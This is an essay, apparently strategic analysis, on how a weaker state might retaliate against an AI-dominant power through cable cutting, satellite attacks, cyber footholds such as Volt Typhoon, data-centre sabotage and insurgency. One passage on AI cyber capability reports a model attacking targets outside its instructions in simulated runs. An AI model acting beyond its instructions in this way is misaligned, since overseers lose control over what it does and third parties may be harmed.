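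Cutting the cables through the Strait of Hormuz would do little direct harm to the United States, since they carry less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth. It would harm the Gulf states far more. Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar rely entirely on these cables for their internet connections, according to TeleGeography figures in ynet's Hebrew edition. The Maritime Executive's *Why Network Engineers Are Worried About the Strait of Hormuz Crisis* (2026) reports that five of the cables run close together because permits have favoured Omani waters.

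This arrangement protects the Gulf states against ordinary faults but not against war. If each of five cables were out of service 5% of the time, and their faults were independent, the chance of all five being out at once would be about one in three million. But when five cables lie on the same strip of seabed, a single cause can disable them all, a common-mode failure that can also affect hidden weapons.

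Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute thinks Iran wants Gulf governments and American companies to worry about their investments and pressure President Trump. If so, the threat works only to the extent that Washington cares about those governments and companies. An AI-dominant power with little need for allies could ignore it.

Iran may also have tried to make the threat more believable. ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) describes at least four vessels that slowed, circled or switched off their tracking systems near cables. The data came from Windward, an Israeli maritime intelligence company, which thought the ships might have been mapping the cables or laying explosives. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval specialist at the think tank RUSI, said the movements could be a coincidence, but that Iran might be demonstrating what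 it could do in a war. Such a demonstration is easier for a state that threatens cables than for one that keeps its last nuclear weapons hidden, because cable routes are public and losing one ship would hardly weaken the threat.

The Red Sea is a bigger target. Cables there carry about 10% of the traffic between the world's regions, and Iran's Houthi allies are nearby in Yemen, though Iran has not publicly threatened those cables. In 2024 a cargo ship that the Houthis had attacked drifted and cut three cables with its anchor. The cuts disrupted an estimated 25% of data traffic between Europe and Asia, according to Global Issues' *Invisible highways* (2026), and one cable took five months to restore, according to RBC-Ukraine. The Houthis denied targeting the cables.

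The fighting in 2026 delayed cable repairs and construction even without a deliberate cut. Repair ships could not safely reach faults on the SEA-ME-WE 5 cable in the Red Sea, and in March a contractor stopped laying the 2Africa cable in the Gulf. In November SEA-ME-WE 5 failed again, 11 kilometres off Pakistan. Arab News' *Pakistan Internet services return to normal after submarine cable fault fixed* gives no cause for the fault, which was resolved within about ten days. Cables fail so often that a fault a few weeks after a threat is weak evidence of an attack.

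### Jamming, missiles and nuclear explosions in orbit

A jammer drowns out a satellite's signal with radio noise. The effect is usually local and ends when the jammer stops, so jamming is useful on a battlefield but does little lasting damage. In 2024, Russian jamming disrupted Ukraine's use of the Starlink satellite network near Kharkiv. A jammer's transmissions also reveal its position, so an AI-dominant power would probably find and destroy it quickly.

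A missile can destroy a satellite, but the fragments threaten other satellites. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter.

Missiles seriously threaten a country that relies on a few large satellites, but they work poorly against a big constellation. Starlink has about 10,000 satellites. To destroy a tenth of them one by one, an enemy would need at least 1,000 interceptors, more than any country is known to have. SpaceX, which runs the network, could replace them in roughly four months at its 2025 launch rate, using about 40 launches of 25 satellites each. Debris could destroy more satellites, but the attacker could not control which ones.

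A nuclear explosion in orbit could damage thousands of satellites. Its radiation immediately harms those in direct view. The Earth's magnetic field then traps electrons from the explosion, which gradually damage the electronics of satellites that pass through them. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Over the following months roughly a third of the satellites then in low orbit failed, including Britain's first. Adding more satellites of the same design in the same orbits would not protect a constellation, because they would be vulnerable to the same radiation.

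### Russia's suspected nuclear anti-satellite weapon

In February 2024 the White House said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon but had not deployed it. Its spokesman, John Kirby, said the weapon posed no immediate threat and could not cause physical destruction on Earth. In May, Mallory Stewart, a senior State Department official, said the weapon was a satellite designed to carry a nuclear device. She also pointed to Cosmos 2553, which Russia had launched in 2022 into an unusual orbit with high radiation. Russia said it was testing electronics there, but Stewart said the radiation was too low for the accelerated tests Russia described. American officials did not claim that Cosmos 2553 itself carried a nuclear weapon.

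Russia denied the accusation. Vladimir Putin said in February 2024 that Russia was "categorically" against putting nuclear weapons in space, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits. But in April, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution from the United States and Japan that reaffirmed this ban. China abstained, and the other 13 members voted in favour. Russia said the resolution should have covered all weapons in space and proposed its own version in May, which failed with seven votes for and seven against.

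The United States has not published the intelligence behind its central claim, so outsiders cannot check it. Russia's veto looks suspicious but is weak evidence for the claim, because Russia had campaigned for years for a broader ban.

If the weapon exists, it might suit residual retaliation better than Poseidon in one respect, because Russia could place it in orbit before a war, where an attack on Russian territory would not destroy it. But other countries can track every large satellite, so Russia could hide only what this one carried. The dominant power might send a spacecraft to inspect or disable the satellite, and finding a bomb would give it a reason to attack, as with a smuggled weapon. Someone would also have to survive and send the order to detonate the bomb.

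### How much they would deter

Cable attacks are reliable but do too little damage to stop a conquest. The table compares the 20 hidden nuclear weapons of the worked example with a plan to cut many cables at once. The assumed figures for the cable plan are a 95% chance of surviving the search, a 90% chance of success, and damage of 1, compared with 100 for a nuclear weapon that arrives. The weaker state is more willing to cut cables than to use nuclear weapons, especially in a lesser dispute.

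| Threat | Chance of the order, invasion | Expected loss, invasion | Chance of the order, trade demand | Expected loss, trade demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 hidden nuclear weapons | 80% | 10 | 1% | 0.13 |
| Attack on many cables | 90% | 0.8 | 50% | 0.4 |

The cable threat would not deter an invasion worth 5. But against a trade demand, it is about three times as strong as the nuclear threat, because the dominant power can believe the weaker state would carry it out. It might therefore help in lesser disputes where a small hidden arsenal is almost useless. The weaker state could also repeat the attack while it still had ships.

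The weaker state would have to announce the threat beforehand to gain these advantages, as with any retaliation that is hard to trace. It may also lose support by making the threat, since its neighbours often share the same cables. The Gulf Bridge International system, for example, links Iran and the Arab Gulf states.

A nuclear explosion in orbit would harm even more bystanders, including China, India and Europe, and some of them might then help the dominant power. A state with few satellites, such as North Korea, would lose little itself. But the United States said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer an attack on its warning satellites with nuclear weapons.

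An attack on satellites might matter most for helping other weapons reach their targets. If the dominant power's missile defence relied on sensors and interceptors in orbit, losing them could raise a surviving missile's chance of getting through from 20% to, say, 50%. With 20 hidden weapons and no common-mode failure, the chance that at least one arrives would then rise from 18% to 40%. The weaker state would have to coordinate the two attacks after losing most of its forces.

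### Whether an AI lead increases the dependence

Kent Bressie of the ICPC said in February 2026 that AI and data centres were helping to drive a large expansion in cable construction, according to Digital Watch's *Setting the Scene* (2026). A power that placed part of its computing abroad, as American companies are doing in the Gulf, would need cables to use it. Its armed forces might need them too. JINSA's *To Protect Undersea Cables in the Middle East* says cables carry the vast majority of American strategic military communications, though JINSA is an advocacy group that wants more spending on protecting them.

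A dominant power could reduce its dependence on undersea cables by keeping its most important computers at home, connecting them over land, and adding spare routes. It could also process data on satellites and drones and send only the results, which would need much less capacity. AI would help least with repairs, because the break must still be reached by specialised ships, which take years to build. Even so, cable cuts would hurt the dominant power's allies and overseas bases more than its own economy.

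Satellites are harder to do without than cables, because the dominant power would rely on them for the continuous coverage it needs to follow mobile missiles. A weaker state could exploit a gap in that coverage only if it disrupted the satellites before or during the disarming attack, since most of its launchers would be gone afterwards. It would therefore be tempted to attack satellites at the first warning, and a false alarm could start a war.

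The dominant power could quickly replace satellites lost to missiles, but after a nuclear explosion in orbit, the replacements would have to survive the lingering radiation. It could prepare by building more radiation-resistant satellites, putting some in higher orbits and keeping drones ready to take over part of the work. These measures would cost more than launching the cheapest constellation, but a country with automated factories might be able to afford them. Until they were in place, a large constellation would provide good protection against missiles but remain vulnerable to a single nuclear explosion.

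## Sabotage and cyberattack inside the dominant power's territory

A weaker state could also prepare its retaliation inside the dominant power's own electricity, water and transport networks. Its hackers can break into a network in peacetime without disrupting it, then use that access to cause damage in a war. Saboteurs can do similar damage by hand. Neither has to get past missile defences. But hackers keep their access only until the defender finds it, and an AI-dominant power would be better at looking for it than any defender so far.

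### Volt Typhoon

American officials believe that China has already prepared a threat of this kind. In May 2023 the United States and its closest intelligence allies exposed the Chinese state-backed hacking group Volt Typhoon. At the time, Microsoft had only "medium confidence" that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis, according to Bamber and Shelley's *Major Cyber Incident* (2026). By February 2024 American agencies had "high confidence" that it was preparing to disrupt essential services. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, lists victims in communications, energy, transport and water, some on the mainland and others in Guam, where the United States has major military bases.

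The agencies inferred the group's purpose from its behaviour. Its targets made little sense for spying, and once inside a network the hackers did almost nothing except learn how it worked and make sure they could return. They had apparently kept access to some networks for at least five years. This would date the campaign to early 2019 or before, although Bamber and Shelley put its start in mid-2021.

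Breaking into a utility's office computers does not by itself let a hacker turn off the power. Most of the break-ins CISA describes were into ordinary office networks. In one confirmed case, the hackers had reached a system that controls physical equipment and could have reached another. No public evidence shows that Volt Typhoon has ever interrupted an American service, so nobody outside the two governments knows how much of this access would work in a war.

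China denies responsibility for Volt Typhoon. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs document *Spokesperson's Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up* (2024), Mao Ning cited Chinese reports claiming that Volt Typhoon is really an international ransomware group. Those reports drew partly on Western research, and John Fokker of the security company Trellix told The Record that one of them used his firm's work to support a false conclusion. China also accuses the United States of preparing similar attacks. *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026) reports Beijing's claim that the National Security Agency prepared to disrupt China's national time service. Both accusations could be true, but outsiders can't check all the intelligence behind either.

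### How access works as a threat

American officials fear that China could use such access to cut off power or close ports, causing panic and slowing the US military's response to a conflict (McLaughlin, 2026, *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*). As with hidden weapons, the threat deters only if American leaders know about it beforehand, but a state that proves it has access to a particular network will soon lose that access.

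The American government largely solved this problem for China by publicising the Volt Typhoon campaign. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials linked the break-ins to American support for Taiwan at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. According to the report, the remarks were indirect, but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning. Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, called the story "complete disinformation" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report*, 2025). If the report is right, China made its threat without revealing any compromised network that the Americans had not already found.

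Sabotage or a cyberattack would probably do far less damage than a nuclear attack. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, but engineers restored it within hours. A longer blackout would be much worse. When a winter storm crippled the Texas power grid in February 2021, more than 4.5 million homes lost electricity, some of them for days, and the state counted 246 deaths. A similar failure across several states would be a national disaster, but a government that expected to win a war might still accept it.

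### What sabotage achieved in Europe

Russia's sabotage in Europe since 2022 shows how governments have responded to smaller attacks. In *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* (2025), Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 3 Russian attacks in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. About a fifth targeted critical infrastructure such as pipelines, cables and power grids. The Associated Press, which counts a wider range of incidents, had linked 145 to Russia or its proxies by December 2025. Both counts depend on governments publicly blaming Russia, which denies involvement.

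Most of the attacks did little damage, but a fire in May 2024 destroyed a Warsaw shopping centre with about 1,400 shops. Poland later blamed Russian intelligence. That July, parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at freight depots in Germany and Britain. German officials said one could have brought down an aircraft if it had ignited in flight.

European governments responded mainly by protecting themselves and punishing Russia. The European Union created new sanctions for such activities in October 2024, and NATO began extra patrols in the Baltic in January 2025. Poland closed Russian consulates and, after an explosion in November 2025 damaged a railway line used to supply Ukraine, assigned up to 10,000 soldiers to guard infrastructure. Russia most wanted Europe to stop arming Ukraine, but the sabotage did not achieve this. Europe kept sending weapons and took on more of the cost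 as American aid fell, though sabotage may have made some governments more cautious in ways that outsiders can't see.

A state facing conquest might achieve more than this, because it would not share Russia's reason to keep its attacks below the level that could bring NATO into the war. However, Russia had a functioning intelligence service to recruit and pay its saboteurs, many of them amateurs whom the police later caught. After a disarming attack, a weaker state might have nobody left to direct its saboteurs.

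### Why access wears out

Suppose a weaker state has 100 footholds in the dominant power's networks and gains no new ones. If the defender finds and removes 10% of those remaining each month, about 28 are left after a year (100 × 0.9¹²). At a removal rate of 40% a month, fewer than one is left on average (100 × 0.6¹² ≈ 0.2).

The table converts this into an expected loss, on a scale where a nuclear weapon that reaches its target does 100 units of damage. It assumes that each working foothold does 0.2 units of damage, that half of the footholds work when needed, and that there is an 80% chance of someone ordering the attack. The damage figure is generous, since 100 working footholds would do a fifth as much damage as one nuclear weapon.

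| Months without new access | Footholds left, 10% found monthly | Expected loss | Footholds left, 40% found monthly | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 8.0 | 100 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 90 | 7.2 | 60 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 73 | 5.8 | 22 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 53 | 4.3 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 28 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The threat would deter an invasion worth 5 for about four months at the lower discovery rate, but for less than a month at the higher rate.

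The American discovery rate has probably been well below 10% a month, because at that rate only about one foothold in 550 would last five years, and CISA found signs of access that old in more than one network. At 2% a month, about 30% would last that long. Even after investigators find an operation, they may be slow to end it. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* describes another Chinese group that the FBI had been investigating since at least 2019, but whose main platforms the authorities seized only in August 2026.

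A state can also replace the access it loses. To keep 100 footholds, it would need 10 new ones a month at the lower discovery rate and 40 at the higher one. Volt Typhoon has shown that it can recover from setbacks. In early 2024, the FBI disrupted a network of hijacked routers that the group used to hide its activity. The group then relied more on another system, which it rebuilt constantly. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that researchers at the telecoms company Lumen have notified hundreds of victims since they first identified this system. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the operation also affected Energy Department facilities.

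But footholds are as vulnerable to common-mode failure as hidden weapons, since a defender that learns how hackers got into one network can look for the same signs in the others. War would also make footholds much harder to renew, because the dominant power could cut its rival's connections to the outside world or kill the people who knew how to use the access. As with attacks on satellites, the weaker state would be tempted to strike at the first warning.

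The defender also can't be sure how many footholds remain, because it can count only those it finds. Finding forty in a month might mean that its networks are nearly clean or that they contain hundreds more. This uncertainty may deter a cautious government longer than the table suggests.

### Does AI help the attacker or the defender?

AI systems became much better at attacking computer networks in 2026. In April, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against active ones.

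In September the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported that the model attacked targets outside its instructions in 29% of simulated runs, compared with 6% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A weaker state that used such a system to maintain its footholds might start an attack that no leader had ordered.

OpenAI's risk classifications rose quickly over the same period. In February it treated a new model as "High" risk in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. By September it had classed Astra as "Critical", the top level of its scale. Like Anthropic's assessment of biological risk, these are a company's judgements about its own products.

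The argument that AI helps weaker attackers depends on how slowly infrastructure operators repair their software. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some systems go years or decades without updates because they must run continuously or the company that made the software has closed. An attacker needs only one flaw, and AI could let a state with few skilled hackers search for flaws in thousands of systems.

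The leading state could defend itself by using its AI to find those flaws first. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected companies so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. OpenAI likewise restricts Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group. A dominant power could also have AI watch every important network for intruders.

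Which side benefits from AI depends on whether the leader can repair its systems before its rival catches up. Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China by seven months. With that lead, finding a flaw first helps only if the operator can fix it within seven months, which many water and power companies could not do today. When Anthropic announced its programme, it said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found still had no fix. For now, AI may help weaker attackers against old infrastructure. A much larger lead would favour the defender, especially if AI could also write, test and install the repairs. Equipment that can't accept new software would have to be replaced, which would take longer.

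### Computing centres as targets

The dominant power's computing centres are an obvious target because its lead depends on them. Most advanced AI chips are in large data centres. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the largest one operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2, which draws about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, calls computing "very centralized" and relatively easy to sabotage. Large data centres are hard to hide and need a great deal of power and cooling. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in 2026 showed that a much weaker state can reach them.

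Data centres could be built underground for protection, but Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. An underground centre would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal employees. A power with automated construction might build one faster, but it would first need the AI lead that the centre was meant to protect.

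Both works are mainly about sabotaging an AI project before it succeeds. Once the dominant power has used its AI to build missile defences and better sensors, destroying its computers would slow further progress but would not remove those systems. The damage would be much greater if the systems needed the same computers to operate.

Spreading the computers over more sites would make them much harder to disable. Suppose the dominant power would lose its lead if more than half its computing stopped, and a weaker state attacks every centre, with an independent 30% chance of disabling each. The attack has a 16% chance of success against five equal centres and about a 0.1% chance against fifty. But if all the centres share a weakness, such as the same control software, and there is a 10% chance that the weaker state can exploit it, the attack's chance of success rises to about 25% with five centres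 and 10% with fifty.

Dispersal also creates new targets, because training a large model across distant sites requires fast links between them. Running a finished model is easier to disperse than training one. The dominant power would also need spare computing capacity that doesn't share the main centres' power supply or software to use its backup copies after an attack.

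## Insurgency and popular resistance against an occupier

A dominant power that found every hidden weapon and removed every hacker from its networks could still face resistance from the people of the country it defeated. Popular resistance has no stockpile to find before the war, and many of the people who will later resist don't yet know that they will. Wu thinks the prospect of it deterred the Soviet Union from attacking China in 1969. But resistance harms the dominant power only if that power wants to hold territory or needs the inhabitants to cooperate, so a power that only wants to disarm its rival and withdraw has little to fear from it.

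### Why strong states lose small wars

France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of about 15,000. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 troops there and still had to leave, and within twenty years an American force of 500,000 had left too. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) attributes such defeats to unequal stakes. The insurgents were fighting for survival, but they could not invade France or the United States, so in those countries the war had to compete with other concerns and other uses of public money, and opposition grew the longer it lasted. Even at the peak of the ground war in 1968, the United States had only about a quarter of 1% of its population in Vietnam, because politics prevented it from sending more.

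Mack argues that dead soldiers and lost equipment matter only when they cause political trouble at home. A victory can cause such trouble too. French troops destroyed the rebel network in the city of Algiers, but the torture they used helped turn people in France against the war, and France gave up Algeria a few years later.

Most of the defeated powers Mack discusses were democracies, and he acknowledges that the Soviet Union crushed resistance in Hungary and Czechoslovakia. But he expects long wars to divide the elites of closed regimes as well, and gives Portugal's dictatorship as an example. In April 1974, soon after he finished his main text, Portuguese officers tired of fighting in Africa overthrew the government. Portugal's African colonies were independent by the end of 1975.

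Mack's explanation implies that resistance works less well when combined with the other threats a weaker state might make. Insurgents benefit from posing no danger to the occupier's homeland. If their government had smuggled a nuclear weapon into one of the occupier's cities, the occupier's public would probably see the war as a matter of survival and accept far greater losses and harsher methods. Mack observes that bombing Dresden caused no moral outrage in wartime Britain, whereas bombing civilian areas in Vietnam caused widespread protest.

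Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, objects to explaining these wars by unequal stakes, because strong states often act as if their survival were at stake when it isn't. He also thinks unequal stakes cannot explain why some of these wars end quickly, or why weak sides have won more often over time. He looks instead at how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one attacks its will to fight. The weak side's indirect strategy is guerrilla war, and the strong side's is what he calls barbarism, mainly the systematic abuse or killing of civilians.

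He tested this on wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other, even after he halved the stronger side's power to allow for its other commitments. When both sides used the same approach, the strong side won 76% of the time. When they used opposite approaches, the weak side won 63% of the time, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years when the approaches were the same.

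His figures for each half-century imply that the 63% rests on only about 22 of 170 wars, those in which the two sides used opposite approaches. The weak side won about 14 of those 22, and about 36 of the others, which his theory expects it to lose. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as failures for the strong side. Choosing the right strategy seems to improve a weak side's chances a great deal, but it accounts for less than a third of the weak sides' successes.

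Arreguín-Toft's most worrying point for a weaker state is that guerrilla war depends on the enemy's restraint, because guerrillas leave their homes and families where the enemy can reach them. In 1900, Boer commanders in South Africa chose to fight on as guerrillas partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. The British won the war after putting Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died.

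In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) studied 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 and found that governments won about four-fifths of them before the First World War but only about two-fifths afterwards. They blame the decline on modern armies' ignorance of the people around them. Nineteenth-century soldiers marched on foot and took much of their food from the countryside, so they had to deal with the inhabitants. Mechanized troops bring their own supplies and see the country from inside vehicles, so they struggle to tell insurgents from bystanders. By punishing the wrong people, they may strengthen the insurgency. Foreign occupiers also lost more often, as did states whose opponents had outside support.

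Many officers disagree, because armoured vehicles protect troops and give them mobility and firepower. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* describes research by Van Wie and Walden, who compared American and British units as they rotated through Iraq. They argue that how commanders use their forces matters as well as the number of vehicles. Even so, Lyall and Wilson's explanation may matter most here, since AI could give an occupier much of the information that mechanized armies have lacked.

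### Resistance without weapons

People can also resist an occupier by striking, refusing to pay taxes or ignoring its orders. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Far more people are willing to join a nonviolent campaign, and large campaigns are more likely to win over the officials, police and soldiers a ruler depends on.

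Those figures are too encouraging for a country under occupation. Nonviolent campaigns had a large advantage against domestic governments but only a slight one in disputes over territory, including those against occupiers. They have also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, compared with 8% of violent ones. Part of the reason may be that campaigns have shrunk, with average peak participation falling from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% in the 2010s. Chenoweth also thinks that movements rely too much on street protests and that governments have become better at defeating them, partly through digital surveillance. The decline began well before today's AI systems.

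### What Iraq and Afghanistan cost the United States

About 4,500 American service members died in the Iraq war and nearly 2,500 in Afghanistan. Brown University's Costs of War project puts the financial cost at about $2.3 trillion for Afghanistan and $1.8 trillion for Iraq and Syria, excluding most of the future cost of caring for veterans. Together, these costs equal a little over 1% of American economic output in those twenty years. Far more of the inhabitants died, as the project estimates that the violence killed about 176,000 people in Afghanistan and around 300,000 in Iraq.

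These losses helped to end both occupations, but the prospect of them had not prevented the invasions. In January 2003 the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said the Iraq war would cost less than $50 billion. Like the weaker state's other threats, resistance deters only if the attacker expects it, and Arreguín-Toft argues that strong states are especially likely to expect a quick victory. A confident attacker may also be willing to risk an occupation because it can stop its losses by leaving, whereas it could not undo the loss of a city.

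### Machines in place of soldiers

If machines did most of the patrolling and fighting, resistance would cause fewer of the deaths that turn an occupier's public against a war. In Iraq, American forces lost about ten people a week for almost nine years. Cutting those deaths by 90% would have left about one a week, which most voters would hardly have noticed. The United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018 without losing a pilot, and the campaign drew much less opposition at home than the Iraq war did.

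The United States left Afghanistan in 2021 even though fewer than 30 American service members had died there in each year from 2015 to 2020. The small losses probably helped three presidents continue the war, but they did not bring victory closer. President Biden also expected Taliban attacks on American troops to resume if they stayed. Fewer deaths may therefore let an occupier stay longer without making it more likely to succeed.

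Machines could do more damage to nonviolent resistance. In Manila in 1986, crowds blocked the tanks that President Marcos had sent against rebel soldiers, and the marines refused to fire on them. Robots would not refuse such an order, and an army of robots could not overthrow its own government to end a war, as Portugal's officers did. People would still have to command and maintain the machines, but resisters would have fewer people to win over, and many of those people might work in another country.

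An occupying force of robots could also have an extreme form of the weakness that Lyall and Wilson describe. With no soldiers drinking tea with shopkeepers or hearing village gossip, it would need another way to learn who was resisting.

### Surveillance in place of informants

The most extensive known attempt to control a population using software is in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app and described the system behind it, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and personal files, and flags behaviour such as using an unusual amount of electricity. Chinese documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists show that in one week of June 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. The authorities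 sent more than 15,000 of them to "education and training", the official name for the region's detention camps.

China says that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attacks since the end of 2016, but outsiders cannot check this freely. Evidence from elsewhere in China also suggests that surveillance reduces unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. Places that had already bought more of it then had less unrest in weather that would normally favour protest.

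The Chinese government relied on people as well as software to control Xinjiang. It advertised around 100,000 security jobs there in about a year and sent more than a million officials to stay with local families. It already controlled the region and shared a language with much of its population. A foreign occupier would have none of these advantages at first, though better AI could translate conversations and do much of the paperwork.

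Israel's surveillance of Palestinians has had weaker results. *The Washington Post* reported in 2021 that Israeli soldiers in the West Bank competed to photograph Palestinians for a facial-recognition system called Blue Wolf. New armed groups still emerged the following year, including the Lions' Den in Nablus. Israel had cameras, sensors and remote-controlled guns along its border with Gaza, but on 7 October 2023 Hamas disabled many of them with drones and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. *The New York Times* later reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan more than a year earlier and wrongly judged it too ambitious for Hamas to carry out. AI might have judged the plan better, but it could also learn its users' assumptions.

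Surveillance can also increase opposition by leading the occupier to detain innocent people. Suppose an occupied country has 20 million adults, 20,000 of whom are insurgents, and an AI system identifies 90% of the insurgents but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Suppose also that for every ten innocent people detained, one person, perhaps a brother or son of a detainee, joins the insurgency. The table compares detaining everyone the system flags with detaining only those whom a second, equally accurate system also flags, assuming the two systems make independent errors.

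| Whom the occupier detains | Insurgents caught | Innocent people detained | New recruits | Insurgents still free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone the first system flags | 18,000 | 199,800 | about 20,000 | about 22,000 |
| Only those both systems flag | 16,200 | about 2,000 | about 200 | about 4,000 |

The occupier detains more than 200,000 people and ends up with a larger insurgency than before when it uses one system, but reduces the insurgency by four-fifths when it uses two. AI could thus solve the problem that Lyall and Wilson identified, because an occupier could use it to determine whom to leave alone.

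The errors are probably not independent, though. An insurgent's flatmate visits the same places, appears in the same pictures and may borrow the same phone, so both systems could wrongly flag the flatmate. The occupier would also find it hard to measure its mistakes, since guilty detainees also say they are innocent. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers accepted an error rate of about 10%. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

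A ruthless occupier may not care that it is detaining innocent people if it can hold enough people to prevent a backlash. Surveillance can also discourage resistance without many arrests. Mack thought that people resist only if they see resistance as a realistic alternative to surrender, and noted that most people in Nazi-occupied Europe did not resist until Germany seemed to be losing. If the first few resistance cells in every town disappeared within days, few other people would try to resist.

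### Automated labour in place of cooperation

An occupier that needs workers is vulnerable to strikes, but the strikers may suffer first. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, after Germany fell behind on its reparations. German miners and railway workers refused to cooperate, and their government printed money to support them. France brought in its own railway staff and got some of the coal moving. Germany abandoned the campaign in September, with its currency worthless. The occupiers left in 1925, after American bankers helped arrange an international agreement on reparations.

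Automated labour would let an occupier replace far more than railway staff. Suppose a conquest is worth 5, of which 4 depends on the inhabitants' work, and holding the territory costs 2. If everyone stops working, the conquest is worth 1 and the occupier loses 1 by staying. If machines can do three-quarters of the missing work, the conquest is worth 4 and the occupier still gains 2.

AI would probably replace some workers much sooner than others. Software can already do much of the work of clerks and translators, but replacing the people who repair power lines and run mines would also require many capable robots. An occupier without enough of these robots would still depend on local electricians and mechanics, who could work slowly or damage equipment without openly striking. That dependence would shrink as the robots arrived, so resistance would have the best chance early in an occupation.

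Automation could also remove one reason for an occupier to keep the population fed and healthy. The Ruhr's miners had some protection because France wanted coal and needed them healthy enough to mine it. People whose work the occupier did not need would lose that bargaining power and would depend on the occupier having other reasons to treat them well.

### Legitimacy and outside help

An occupier that wants to leave behind a friendly government needs local soldiers who are loyal to that government, and machines can't provide that loyalty. The United States spent about $88 billion on Afghanistan's security forces, which had around 300,000 members on paper. They collapsed within weeks in August 2021, largely because few of them were willing to die for the government. Better surveillance might have found more Taliban fighters, but it would not have made Afghan soldiers more loyal. A dominant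 power willing to rule indefinitely by force would not need the loyalty of local soldiers.

Outside opinion has already limited one military's use of AI-era surveillance. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. Portugal was vulnerable to similar pressure in the 1970s because, as Mack points out, it relied on NATO countries for arms. A dominant power that made its own chips, models and weapons would have no foreign supplier that could cut it off. Its employees and voters might still object, but only if they knew what was happening, and fewer soldiers would return to tell them if machines did the fighting.

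Neighbouring countries could help the resistance more directly. Arreguín-Toft considers sanctuary essential to guerrilla war, and the Taliban had it in Pakistan for twenty years. A neighbour could also supply cheap drones and open AI models, which would let insurgents destroy the occupier's machines even if they rarely saw a soldier. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, rebels used commercial and home-made drones to help capture its bases, but the army later acquired many more drones and jammers. An AI-dominant power would start with that advantage and could watch every border crossing. A neighbour that helped the insurgents would also risk becoming the next target.

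## A worked case: Iran's retaliation in the 2026 war

In 2026 the United States and Israel killed Iran's leader on the first day of a war and spent about 40 days bombing Iran's missiles, but still came under fire. This war is the closest recent example of residual retaliation. It allows a rough check of all four parts of the test: whether weapons survive, whether anyone orders their use, whether they reach their targets, and whether the damage exceeds what the attacker hoped to gain.

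### Nine months of war

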